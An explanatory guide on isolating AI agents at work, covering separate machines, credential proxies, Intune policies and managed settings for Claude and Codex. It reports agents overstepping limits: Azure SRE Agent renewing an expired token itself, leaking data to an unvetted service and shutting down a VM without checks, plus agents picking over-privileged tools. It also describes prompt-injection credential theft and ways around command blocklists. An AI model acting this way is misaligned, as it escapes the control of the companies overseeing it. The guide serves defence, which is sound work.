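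During the first phase, before the proxy is in place, any key the agent needs is inside the VM, where a malicious component can read it. The outgoing filter reduces the risk of theft but doesn't remove it, since PromptArmor showed with Claude Cowork that data can leave through an approved address. A company that stops after the first phase should put nothing in the VM beyond a limited staging key.

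### What the developer gains and loses

On a separate computer, a kernel flaw lets an attacker take over only the agent's machine, whereas in an agent profile it could expose the developer's password manager. To get from the agent's machine to the laptop, the attacker needs another way in, such as a file the developer opens or a service that accepts connections from the network.

An agent on a separate computer can't easily reach the laptop's local services, such as the developer's database tool, because they usually accept connections only from the machine they run on. It also can't use the laptop's VPN connection.

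Security staff can usually see more on a separate computer than in a local VM, because the company can install its normal security software there. Microsoft recommends doing this and placing agents' machines in a group with stricter rules. If the software raises an alarm, the company can disconnect the machine without interrupting the developer. The overnight tests also keep running when the laptop is closed.

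The code the agent returns is as risky as it would be with a second account, so the developer should still run tests on the agent's machine and review the changes before bringing them over.

The main drawback of a separate computer is that the agent can't open files on the employee's own machine. If a developer wants it to look at a screenshot, someone has to send it. This is a small nuisance for the developer, whose code is already on a server, but a bigger one for the accountant from the last section. The invoices, the payments spreadsheet and perhaps the accounting program would all have to be on the agent's computer, and the program might need another licence. If the accountant copies the whole finance folder across to save time, the separate computer no longer protects those files.

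The delay is probably smaller than people fear. The agent's commands run next to its copy of the files, so they don't each cross the internet. The developer mostly notices the wait when the machine starts, large files move, or the remote desktop responds slowly. Builds may be faster or slower than on the laptop, depending on the machine the company pays for. Neither Microsoft's announcement nor NVIDIA's design gives speeds, so a company should time its own tests on both.

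They don't give prices either. Cruz mentions that users can try OpenClaw on a $5 virtual server, which is normally a monthly price. That may be enough for a gateway that passes messages to an AI model elsewhere, but building a large product takes more memory and processing power. Staff time may cost more than the machine, because someone has to update each computer, manage its accounts and read its logs. A company could begin by giving separate computers to the few employees whose agents run untrusted code or work overnight, and use agent profiles for short tasks.

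### A second computer with the same logins

TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* rates the isolation of a dedicated Mac mini as "medium", below a VM or a container. This seems odd, since a Mac mini shares neither a kernel nor a disk with the laptop. The article's reason is that it "runs on a real machine with real credentials", which has more to do with how people tend to set up a Mac mini than with the hardware.

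Suppose the developer buys a Mac mini for OpenClaw and connects it to the office network. To make the agent useful, the developer copies over the SSH key, signs in to the browser and email, and turns on the synced company drive. The agent can now log in to the same servers as the developer, send email in the developer's name and delete shared files for every colleague. An attacker who misleads the agent doesn't need to break into the laptop, because almost everything worth stealing is also on the Mac mini or can be reached with a login stored there.

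| Risk | Agent profile on the laptop | Separate computer with the developer's logins | Separate computer with its own logins and restricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel flaw | May expose the developer's files and keys | Exposes the copies and logins on that computer | Exposes only the agent's files and logins |
| Unprotected database tool on the laptop | Usually reachable | Normally out of reach | Out of reach |
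| Company email | Out of reach until someone signs in | The agent can write as the developer | Only a mailbox of its own, if it needs one |
| Synced company drive | Out of reach until someone signs in | One deletion can spread to colleagues | Out of reach |
| Internal servers | Usually reachable when the VPN is on | Reachable from the office network | Only those the task needs |
| Cleaning up | Delete the account and check the laptop | Wipe the computer and replace all the developer's logins | Wipe the computer and replace the agent's logins |

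The Mac mini with the developer's logins protects email and the synced drive less well than a free, carefully maintained agent profile. It may also be harder to supervise because it runs unattended.

Connecting the agent's computer to the office network is a risk even if the agent has no personal logins. Many companies let any computer in the office reach internal wikis, printers and test systems, some of which have weak passwords or none. An attacker who compromised the agent's Mac mini could use it to search for them. SecurityScorecard therefore recommends dividing the network into segments, so that an attacker who takes over one machine can't move freely to the others. The Azure version of NVIDIA's design goes further and blocks the agent's VM from reaching the company's internal addresses.

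At home or in a small office, the guest Wi-Fi network can often provide part of this isolation, because many routers block guest devices from reaching the other devices. Before installing the agent, the developer can check this by trying to open an internal site and the laptop's shared folders from the agent's computer.

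## Keeping production credentials and network shares out of reach

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent out the cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Safeguards that check whether an action fits the user's wishes are little help when the user supplies the instruction. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A model that refused to send keys anywhere couldn't help with legitimate jobs such as setting up a new server.

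Anthropic names two boundaries that would have kept the credentials from leaking. A file limit that hid the credentials folder would have left Claude with no credentials to send, and egress control would have blocked the upload whatever the reason for it. If a company can have only one, the file limit is probably better, because an agent that can read a production key can use it to delete servers through the cloud provider's own address, which egress control may have to allow. Data can also leave through an approved address, as it did from Claude Cowork.

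After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They then added a canary string, a unique piece of text that would show up in the records if an agent read the message. A company can't easily control everything its agents read, so it's more practical to control which credentials they have.

### Where access hides on a work computer

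Deleting the obvious key files isn't enough, because a work computer stores access in several other forms.

| Where access hides | How to keep it out of the agent profile | How to test from the agent profile |
|---|---|---|
| Key files | Close the developer's home folder, clone the repository, and issue new keys for the agent | Try to open a dummy key file in the developer's home folder, then search the agent's own files for keys |
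| Environment variables | Start the agent from its own login session, and remove keys from settings that apply to all users | Run `env` on a Mac or `Get-ChildItem Env:` in PowerShell and look for keys |
| Browser sessions | Use a new browser profile with syncing off | Open company email and the cloud provider's site, which should both ask for a login |
| Single sign-on tickets | Use a local account and connect no work account to it | Run `klist`, and on Windows also `dsregcmd /status` |
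| Mapped shares | Connect no shares and save no server passwords | Enter the share's full network address and expect a refusal or a login request |
| Synced folders | Leave the syncing application signed out | Check that no company folder appears after a restart |
| VPN connection | Disconnect it, or block internal addresses for the agent's account | With the VPN on, try an internal site by name and by numeric address |

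Environment variables are short pieces of text that a program receives when it starts and normally passes to any program it launches. Developers often put keys there to keep them out of the code. If a developer loads the production cloud key into a terminal and launches the agent from it, the agent has the key without opening a file. A second account prevents this only if the agent starts in its own session. Windows also has system-wide variables that every account receives, and a Mac can set variables for all users in a shared start-up file, so an old key in either place will also be present in the agent profile.

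Single sign-on tickets are harder to notice because nothing on the screen looks like a password. When an employee signs in to a company account, the computer obtains a ticket that proves who they are and presents it to file servers and internal sites, so an agent in the same session can open those services without logging in. In a clean agent profile, the `klist` command, which lists the tickets that many office networks use, should find none. For Microsoft's cloud logins, the "AzureAdPrt" line in the output of `dsregcmd /status` should read "NO".

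People tend to remove the shortcut to a network share but leave the access in place. If the finance share's drive letter, F:, is removed, an agent running under an account that the file server accepts can still open the invoices using the server's full address. Windows may also automatically try the current account's name and password on the server, so the agent's account shouldn't reuse a name and password that exist there. Some shares are open to everyone on the network, and only the server's administrator can close those.

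The accountant's agent does need some of the finance share. The administrator can give it a separate file server login that can only read this quarter's invoices folder and write reports to an empty folder. It's worth checking the invoices folder for passwords first, since shared folders often contain them in old scripts or spreadsheets.

The person running these tests should type the commands rather than ask the agent to run them, because if a boundary has failed and the agent opens a real key, it also sends the key's contents to the model provider. Once the tests show that the dummy file can't be read, asking the agent to open it is a useful second test.

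*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026), a study of coding agents under company security rules, used a more thorough version of this routine. Before each run, a set of probes attempted every forbidden operation. Other probes tried ways around the rules, such as contacting a numeric address instead of a name or starting a second program to make the connection. A third group checked that permitted operations still worked. If any required probe failed, the researchers discarded the computer and started a fresh one. A company could run a shorter set every time the agent profile starts, because one careless login after a test can make its result invalid.

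It's unsafe to assume the agent's maker has turned the limits on. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 coding agents for ten security mechanisms and confirmed 205 cases in which a product had one. In 109 of those cases, the user has to turn the mechanism on.

### What the agent gets instead

For the invoice page, the agent should have its own login to the code server and to the staging system, so that the company can cancel its access without logging the employee out. In Claude Cowork's original design, the user's credentials stayed in the laptop's keychain, and the virtual machine received a token with fewer rights for that session. Anthropic could cancel that token without logging the user out.

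Some companies fill their staging system with a copy of the real customer database or use the same administrator password for staging and production. In either case, the staging key exposes much of what the production key would. The company should fill staging with invented customer records and check that staging logins fail on the production system.

The agent can finish the invoice page without production access because it doesn't have to publish the result. The developer reviews the change, and the company's deployment system, which holds the production key, puts it on the live site. But the instructions for that system are often files in the same repository, so an agent that can edit them could make the system print its key or run a harmful command. Changes to those files need a separate reviewer.

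If a task requires information from production, a read-only login may be enough. Anthropic notes that an agent that can only read a database is suitable for far more uses than one that can write to it. But a read-only login may still expose every customer record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates least privilege into several levels, which lets a company limit access more precisely. For the invoice page, the company can decide whether the agent sees a database tool, whether the current step requires it, which table and rows a query may touch, and whether the answer includes customers' names. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second should get even less access.

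Expiry dates limit how long a stolen key is useful. A token that lasts an hour is much better than a forgotten one from three years ago. But a short expiry does little against an attack like the one in Anthropic's exercise, where the thief could start using the key within seconds, so the token also needs narrow rights. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic cut standing access to customer data and model weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

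Telling an agent to prefer a weaker login doesn't work well if it also has a powerful one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with fewer rights would have been enough. Six chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), such choices become more common after a tool fails, and an instruction to follow least privilege then helps only slightly. Labelling each tool with its level of access makes the instruction more effective, but the paper still treats enforcement from outside the agent as necessary.

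### Using a credential without holding it

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running. It needs production access to do this work, so it is a hard test of least privilege. In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (August 2026), Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe what they learned from a year with the agent in production.

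The paper reports four failures, none of which involved an attacker. When its access token expired, the agent worked out how to request a new one, got a person to complete the login, and saved the result for reuse. It sent a test image to an unvetted outside service because it had no tool for reading the image's text. It found a customer's secret during an investigation, quoted it in its findings, and stored it in memory with a note never to use it. It also shut down a virtual machine after some of the required safety checks became unavailable, because the situation resembled an earlier one where shutting down was safe.

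The expired token is the most instructive failure for a company that relies on short-lived keys. Expiry didn't remove the agent's access, because the agent could read the program that handled logins and repeat its steps. Microsoft therefore moved the login machinery out of the agent's reach and adopted the rule that the sandbox "can use credentials, but it can't possess them". A credential proxy like the one in NVIDIA's design makes this possible by adding the real key to a request outside the sandbox:

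1. A tool in the sandbox asks for a login in its usual way and receives a handle, a meaningless piece of text that stands in for the key.
2. The tool sends its request to the proxy with the handle attached.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, and that the destination and the operation are the approved ones.
4. The proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request.
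5. The handle stops working, so sending it again achieves nothing.

An attacker who persuades the agent to send out everything it holds gets only a handle that has already been used. Ordinary tools work without modification, which matters because few companies could rewrite them. Microsoft concluded that an egress filter alone wouldn't be enough, because the agent has to reach the same services where a thief would use a stolen key.

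Microsoft's security documentation for the product describes the same proxy, but it includes a step in which a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process in the sandbox. Code in that process might be able to see the token for that call. Tokens for individual tool calls work only once, but those for the agent's Azure identity last about an hour. A customer that depends on the agent never holding a key should ask Microsoft which design applies to each tool it plans to use.

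A proxy protects the key but doesn't check whether a request is safe. When the agent shut down the virtual machine, it used a valid login and had permission for the operation. In August, Microsoft's production rules let the agent read on its own, required a person to approve every change, and banned deletions. Microsoft is building a separate check based on the operation, the target and the evidence, so that the agent can restart a disposable test machine without waiting for a person's approval.

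The proxy also does not protect secrets that arrive as data, such as a password in a configuration file or a log. Microsoft was testing, so far only internally, a filter that removes recognised secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it.

The product's settings are also worth checking. Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources* lists read-only access as the default. In June, the network guide listed "Unrestricted" mode as the default, though Microsoft recommends that mode only for short-term testing without sensitive data. When the agent's own login lacks a permission, the agent can ask the user to approve the action and then carry it out with the user's credentials. An engineer with full production rights who approves such requests without reading them effectively gives the agent those rights.

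Mehta and Agarwal also found an action that was blocked through one tool but possible through another. A company should therefore test whether an agent can produce the forbidden result with any of its tools, not just whether a particular command is blocked.

A smaller company can build a simpler proxy. In *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a relay program adds the model provider's key to the agent's requests, so the agent never holds the key. By default, the relay forwards only text-generation requests and blocks the provider's file storage, the kind of service that received the stolen documents in the Cowork leak. For the invoice page, a similar program could hold the staging database password and run one type of query for the agent, such as looking up an invoice's status.

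### One thousand hostile documents

Better models fall for prompt injection less often, but keeping production credentials and network shares out of reach still matters because a company's agents may face many attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the agents read 1,000 hostile documents. On average, one attack would succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

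If 300 employees each have an agent that reads 200 web pages, emails and files a day, and one in 1,000 of those is hostile, the company's agents will read 1,000 hostile documents in about 17 days. These figures are invented, but a company can substitute its own.

The 63% figure assumes that the result of each attempt is independent of the others. The expected number of successes, one, doesn't depend on this. In practice, attackers copy what works. If all 1,000 documents contained the same text, it might fail every time against a given model or succeed nearly every time. The chance of any success would then be much lower than 63%, but a successful attack could hit hundreds of agents at once.

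In published tests, repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent, evidently because some attacks keep failing however often they are repeated. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time within 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted. Independent attempts would give 9.5%. For the older Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independent attempts would give 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

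The attack success rate also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An agent that clicks through the accountant's old software may be in much more danger than one that edits the invoice page.

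Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But it refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic compared. A model that resists hidden text in a document may still follow a harmful prompt that a user pastes in, which is how the February exercise worked.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports that no injection succeeded in 209 decisive tests on three models, with or without access controls, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 1.8%, which would still allow 18 successes in 1,000. Without access controls, the same agents also made 57 changes beyond what their tasks called for, even though no injection had succeeded, while an access list blocked all such attempts.

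Moving an agent to a separate account or computer greatly reduces what the company loses from a successful attack. It doesn't make the agent's model harder to fool, so the expected number of successful attacks is still one. But an attack that reaches only the staging key could wreck a test system that the developer can rebuild, whereas one that reaches the production key could delete the customer database.

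### How much work the limits prevent

One objection to restricting an agent's access is that an agent without access is useless. Mehta and Agarwal argue that the authority that makes an agent risky also makes it useful, and that an agent saves no work if a person has to approve every meaningful step. Several studies from 2026 measured how much restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness.

| Limit | Change in successful work | Source |
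|---|---|---|
| No administrator rights | 72.5% to 66.9% of runs | Davidovich and colleagues |
| No administrator rights, approved addresses only, most folders read-only | 72.5% to 65.1% of runs | Davidovich and colleagues |
| List of permitted actions | 68 of 69 sessions to 60 of 68 | *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* |
| File access limited to certain folders | Up 0.3 points | Zhu and colleagues |
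| List of permitted commands | Down 1.5 points | Zhu and colleagues |
| No network access | Down 24.5 points | Zhu and colleagues |
| Read-only mode | Down 34.0 points | Zhu and colleagues |

The figures come from different tasks and shouldn't be ranked against one another, but within each study the agents mainly lost work that needed the blocked access. Zhu and colleagues gave six coding agents ordinary programming tasks with attacks planted in their environment. Cutting off the network reduced the share of attacks that took effect from 57.1% to 0.8%. Almost all the lost work needed the network, and the agents did equally well on local code. In read-only mode, the main loss was that agents couldn't save changes they had been asked to make. Limiting which folders they could use reduced the share of successful attacks by 48.1 percentage points without any loss of work, because the tasks didn't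 need the other folders.

Davidovich and colleagues found much the same when they tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 89 tasks. Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest rules, and the rates in the table exclude them. The standard solution still worked for 50 of the remaining 82, and the success rate on those fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that required a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company can therefore predict how proposed limits will affect an agent by having someone complete a typical task under them. If the usual method works, the agent will probably manage too.

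The losses also varied between products, from 7.1 to 18.3 points over all 89 tasks, and the agent that lost least, Grok 4.5, cost 167% more to run. When the agents hit a restriction, they rarely gave up and often tried to rebuild a missing tool from its source code. Many ran out of time. They hadn't been told about the restrictions, so a short note on what is blocked, along with preinstalled tools, would probably save some of that effort. It might also make agents less likely to look for a login with more access after a failure.

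Neither study tested the removal of production credentials. Davidovich and colleagues let every file that an ordinary user could read stay readable, because their rules were meant to prevent tampering. Hiding a production key from the agent that fixes the invoice page should barely affect its work, because the task never uses the key. An agent that repairs live services would lose most of its value without production credentials, so the company has to pay for a proxy and a reviewer.

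Limiting an agent's access to what each task needs protects better than limiting it by job title, but it produces more mistakes. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested both approaches on 600 invented office tasks, weighting each permission by its risk. Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the exposure. Adding a small AI model that read the task description and chose the permissions raised this to 84.4%. In the main comparison, though, that model withheld a necessary permission from 21% of tasks, and a larger commercial model did so for 11%. Both missed Noyan's target of under 10%. Someone who can write the task description can also word it so that such a model grants too much access.

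*PRISM* (Luo, Shen et al., 2026) tested which tools an agent needs by removing tools in a resettable sandbox, rerunning the task and checking whether it still succeeded. This cut the number of tools per role by 78.3% and the share of high-risk tools an attacker could reach from 100% to 15.9%. The agents completed 78.2% of tasks, though with models that are now well out of date. A company with a few repeated tasks can do this by hand, starting with the invoice page, by removing one login at a time and checking whether the tests still pass.

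However carefully the company chooses what to block, it will sometimes block access that an agent needs, so developers need a quick way to get a missing permission. If that takes three days, people will give the agent their own login. It works better if the developer requests the specific permission for that task, a colleague approves it within the hour, and it expires the same evening.

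## Enforcing the limits through device management

A developer can carefully set up an agent profile, then undo much of its protection a week later by typing one password into the agent's browser. A company with 300 laptops can't check each one by hand. Device management (MDM) software applies the same settings to every laptop and reports any that don't match. Companies have long used it for disk encryption and system updates. Its controls for AI agents are much newer, and several of Microsoft's were still in preview in early December 2026.

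### From enrolment to a refused sign-in

Microsoft's management service, Intune, covers Windows, macOS, Linux and phones, according to Microsoft's *Device security*. Other services, such as Jamf Pro for Macs, work in much the same way:

1. An employee or the IT department enrols the laptop, which registers it with the service. From then on, the operating system accepts settings from the service.
2. The service sends the laptop its settings. A Mac receives them as configuration profiles, and a Windows laptop keeps many of them in the registry, the system's database of settings.
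3. The laptop reports its condition, for instance whether its disk is encrypted. The service compares the report with the company's rules and marks the laptop compliant or non-compliant.
4. When the employee signs in to email or another company service, the login system looks up that mark. This is conditional access, a rule that admits a user to company services only from a device that meets set requirements.

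A setting can prevent an action, such as an agent starting local MCP servers. A compliance check only detects a forbidden program after somebody has installed it. Conditional access then cuts the laptop off from company services, but the program stays on the laptop and can keep running.

For the developer, that cut-off protects only some of the ten resources. Email and the online copy of the company drive become unavailable because they use the company login. The SSH key and the production cloud key are still on the disk, and they usually work without the company's login service. An agent could therefore delete a live server from a laptop that can no longer open email. If the company suspects an attack, it has to cancel those keys separately.

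Security software can trigger the same cut-off. In an example from *Advanced threat protection*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft Defender rates a device as high-risk, Intune marks it non-compliant, and conditional access blocks it while the security team investigates. This is useful when an agent runs something malicious while nobody is awake to respond.

Agents can also let employees bypass conditional access. Nair (2026), in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*, points out that an employee on a blocked laptop might ask an AI agent to fetch information from their inbox. A cloud agent with its own connection to the mailbox could plausibly do this, and such connections are becoming common. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Deployment Options for Claude Desktop* (2026) describes a connector that gives Claude access to Microsoft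 365 mail. The company should therefore apply device requirements to the agent service as well as the mailbox. For Claude Cowork's cloud sessions, Anthropic lets an organisation require a trusted device and a recent sign-in.

### Cutting off laptops with unapproved agents

In November 2026, Microsoft introduced a software compliance policy for Windows that marks a laptop as non-compliant if it has a forbidden program installed. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* explains the set-up. An administrator looks up the program's identifier, adds it to a list of restricted software, and assigns the policy to a group of people or devices. Non-compliant status affects a laptop's access only if a separate conditional access policy requires compliant devices.

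Suppose the company forbids ChatGPT's desktop application and the developer installs it. Intune finds it and marks the laptop non-compliant. Conditional access then blocks the whole laptop from protected company services, even while the application is idle. The developer can't open email, or the code server if it uses the company login. After uninstalling the application, the developer can request an immediate check and regain access once Intune confirms that the laptop is compliant.

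The policy checks only whether a program is installed, so IT doesn't have to catch the agent misbehaving. But a developer who never opened the application loses the same access as one whose agent was copying files. KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* recommends taking an inventory first, testing on a small group, and using conditional access's report-only mode to see whom the rule would block. Microsoft also lets administrators write a message that explains the block, which could prevent many help desk calls.

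The policy depends on Intune's application inventory, which is off until an administrator assigns a collection policy. KBY Technologies says the inventory covers only Windows 10 and 11 devices that are enrolled in Intune and joined to Entra, Microsoft's login service. An active device reports several times a day, so a new agent may run for hours before it appears in the inventory.

A larger gap is that many coding agents aren't ordinary Windows applications. The preview can't list editor extensions, standalone executables or packages from npm, a public catalogue of programming tools. A developer could install a forbidden command-line agent from npm, and the laptop would still count as compliant. An administrator could list the editor that hosts an extension, but that would cut off every developer who uses the editor. The policy suits desktop applications much better than programmers' tools.

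Other tools can help IT find the agents that the policy misses. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview, part of its Agent 365 management product, that uses Defender and Intune to discover unapproved agents. HTMD Blog's *Microsoft Intune Adds Local AI Agent Inventory* lists what Intune records about each agent, including its publisher, its location, how it got there and which program hosts it. If the inventory shows a forbidden extension, IT can at least ask the developer to remove it.

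Microsoft also offers a set of restrictions aimed at OpenClaw. According to HTMD Blog's *New Local AI Agent Security Baseline in MS Intune*, they combine firewall rules with limits on the software that local agents commonly need. The restrictions may break legitimate programs that use Node.js, which runs many programming tools, or the Windows Subsystem for Linux. They could work well in the finance department, where few people need either, but a web developer would probably lose tools the job requires.

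The software compliance policy was still in public preview on 3 December, when Microsoft described it again in its monthly security roundup.

### A ceiling for approved agents

The agent containment policy restricts what company-approved agents can do. With MXC alone, the agent's maker or the developer lists the files and network connections that the agent's code may use. The new policy lets IT set limits that no list can exceed.

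For each folder, an administrator chooses to deny access, allow reading, or allow reading and writing. The administrator also decides whether the agent may connect to other programs on the laptop or to outside addresses. The policy can apply to every MXC-enabled agent that Microsoft recognises or to one in particular. For the invoice page, the ceiling might look like this:

| What the agent might request | Ceiling | Reason |
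|---|---|---|
| Cloned repository | Read and write | The agent has to change the code |
| Programming tools | Read-only | Tests need them, but the agent shouldn't replace them |
| Folder with the SSH key | Deny | The task doesn't use it |
| Folder with the production cloud key | Deny | The task doesn't use it |
| Connections within the laptop | Off, unless the tests need a local database | The developer may have an unprotected database tool open |
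| Outside connections | Off | The tests don't need the internet |

Suppose GitHub Copilot CLI requests a container that can read the developer's whole home folder. Windows compares the request with the ceiling, refuses it, and returns enough information for the agent to try again. A second request for only the repository and the tools succeeds without the developer having to approve anything.

The option to deny a folder is welcome because it was unclear in October whether MXC supported denied paths on Windows. A company should still test whether a denied folder stays blocked when it is inside a permitted one. Keeping the production key away from the repository is safer.

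Windows checks the ceiling only when an agent requests a container, so it doesn't apply to an agent's main program when that runs outside a container, or to a command the user allows to run without a sandbox. The company has to turn off unsandboxed commands in the agent's own settings.

So far, the policy applies only to process containers and to MXC-enabled agents that Defender identifies. The first two such agents are GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Claude Code and OpenClaw aren't on the initial list, even though OpenClaw can use MXC.

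Sources differ on whether the policy is available yet. Microsoft's guide of 17 November gives instructions as if customers could already use it, while Microsoft's overview from the same day describes it as "rolling out". Nair wrote on 20 November that it was in private preview, which normally means only invited customers have it. Administrators can check whether their company has it by looking for "Agent containment" under "Endpoint security" in Intune. A company without the policy can prepare by recording what its agents use, because MXC's learning and permissive modes are generally available (Burgerhout, 2026, *Microsoft Ignite 2026*).

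Defender's runtime protection for agents fills some of the gaps. Burgerhout reports that it is generally available on Windows for customers with Defender for Endpoint P2, the more expensive plan, and that administrators can choose between auditing and blocking. For some agents the protection is specific to the product, and for others it relies on network traffic. Nair (2026) says in *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune* that Microsoft's antivirus must run in active mode, so a company that mainly uses another supplier's antivirus may not be able to use the protection.

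| Agent on a Windows laptop | Can the compliance policy list it? | Does the initial containment policy cover it? | Does Defender's runtime protection cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's desktop application | Yes | No | Yes, through the network |
| Claude Desktop | Yes, if it appears in the inventory | No | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot CLI from npm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Codex CLI from npm | No | Yes | Not on Burgerhout's list |
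| Claude Code extension for VS Code | No | No | Yes |
| OpenClaw from npm | No | No | Yes, through the network |

### Administrator settings in Claude Desktop

Agent makers also provide settings that a company can enforce through Intune or another management service. These settings can control features that the operating system can't easily tell apart, such as an MCP server and an ordinary file tool inside the same application. But the agent's own software applies the settings, so they depend on that software working correctly.

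Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop* lists settings for Team and Enterprise customers. The most relevant ones start out permissive:

| Setting | Default | What a stricter value does |
|---|---|---|
| `isLocalDevMcpEnabled` | On | Stops local MCP servers |
| `isDesktopExtensionEnabled` | On | Stops desktop extensions |
| `allowedWorkspaceFolders` | No restriction | Limits the folders that a user can connect to Cowork |
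| `isClaudeCodeForDesktopEnabled` | On | Removes Claude Code from the application |
| `secureVmFeaturesEnabled` | On | Removes Cowork from the application |
| `forceLoginOrgUUID` | Not set | Admits only accounts from the listed organisations |

A company that wants no local MCP servers should turn off both the first two settings, because a desktop extension can run its own local server. If the accountant's laptop has both settings off and the invoices folder approved, a Cowork session can still read the invoices but can't start an add-on that opens the tax forms. The folder setting matters for cloud sessions too, since they reach the laptop's files through the same application.

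On the Enterprise plan, an owner can also manage several of these controls from Anthropic's website. The owner can mark a folder as read-only, but this restricts only Claude's file tools. In the part of the application that runs Claude Code, commands and MCP servers can still change the folder. If a setting on the laptop conflicts with one on the website, the laptop's setting applies even if it is less strict, so a forgotten test policy on the laptop could override a newer restriction without anyone noticing.

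Anthropic's list has no setting for computer use. On business plans, the feature is off until an owner turns it on, so a company can block it for its own accounts by leaving it off. That doesn't cover an employee who signs in with a personal account. On a Mac, the company can also deny the Claude application permission to record the screen and control other applications.

Different rules apply when a company runs Claude Desktop with models from another cloud provider. Anthropic's *Configuration reference* explains that company settings replace the user's own unless the company sets only update or network proxy options, in which case users can still edit everything else. The rule that limits sign-in to particular organisations has no effect in these deployments.

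According to Anthropic, an administrator of the same deployments can install an MCP server that users can't remove, and mark each of its tools as allowed, blocked or subject to approval. For the accountant, the company could allow a tool that looks up payments, require approval for one that prepares them, and block one that releases them.

### Managed settings for Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session. A default can turn the network off when Codex starts, but the developer can turn it back on. Any limit that protects a production key should therefore be set as a requirement.

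Requirements can rule out Codex's unsandboxed mode, which helps stop users from rerunning blocked commands without protection. They can also restrict MCP servers to an approved list, forbid particular commands, and disable computer use with `computer_use = false`. *Running Codex safely* describes similar rules that OpenAI applies to its own staff. These rules require a sandbox, block unwanted network destinations, and require approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar one.

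Another requirement stops Codex from reading files and folders that an administrator lists, such as the folder with the SSH key and all settings files ending in `.env`, where developers often keep keys. On Windows, however, OpenAI's guide says the rule covers Codex's own file tools but not the commands it runs, so a one-line command may still print the production key. A Windows laptop needs another boundary for that key, such as an agent profile or the containment policy.

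OpenAI can deliver requirements from the cloud when an employee signs in with a business account. Codex keeps a temporary copy on the laptop, but if it has no valid copy and can't fetch the requirements, it starts without them. This lets a developer keep working when OpenAI's service is down, but a new laptop on a bad connection may run an unrestricted agent, and a user could deliberately cause the same failure by blocking the address Codex fetches the requirements from. The employer can avoid this by also installing the requirements on the laptop through device management and checking that ordinary users can't edit the file.

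Overlapping groups can leave another gap. If the developer belongs to both the engineering and payments groups, Codex applies only the first matching set of cloud rules and ignores the second, even on matters the first doesn't cover.

Claude Code has a similar system. Claude Skills Guide's *Claude Code Managed Settings Enterprise (2026)*, an unofficial guide, describes a managed settings file that overrides user and project settings. A company can deliver the file from Anthropic's servers, through device management, or by placing it in a protected folder. PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* includes an option that makes Claude Code ignore every permission rule except the company's. Without this option, a developer could add a rule allowing actions that the company's rules don't cover.

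According to an unofficial copy of its documentation on Mintlify, Claude Code also keeps running with the last settings it received if it can't reach the settings server. As with Codex, settings installed through device management are more dependable.

Rules that block commands by name can be bypassed. The unofficial guide's example forbids `curl` and `wget`, two common programs for transferring data, but an agent that can write and run code can make the same connection with a few lines of Python. These rules prevent careless use, but a company that wants to stop data leaving needs to control outbound network traffic from every program the agent starts.

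The company also needs records of what the agents did. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* notes that OpenAI's Compliance API doesn't cover Codex when it runs on an employee's computer. A company can use the managed defaults to have Codex send activity records to its own system, but users can change those defaults. PromptArmor suggests instead enforcing a hook, which is a small script that Codex runs at set points in its work.

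Each of these products has its own file format and its own terms for the same ideas, so a company with several agents has to write the same policy several times. In September, Solo.io, a cloud-management company, announced agentdesktop, a free tool that translates a central policy into each agent's format. It supplements device management. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) found in *Solo.io Pushes Agentic AI Governance to the Desktop with Open-Source agentdesktop* that the code wasn't yet available five days after the announcement. Until such a tool is proven, a company can save a lot of work by approving one or two agents instead of six.

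### Macs and privilege-management tools

Microsoft's compliance and containment policies for agents apply to Windows, so a company with Macs has to rely more on Apple's controls. A management service can send a Mac a profile that sets privacy controls for individual applications. According to BeyondTrust, these profiles can block applications from accessing removable drives or the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, recording the screen, and controlling other applications.

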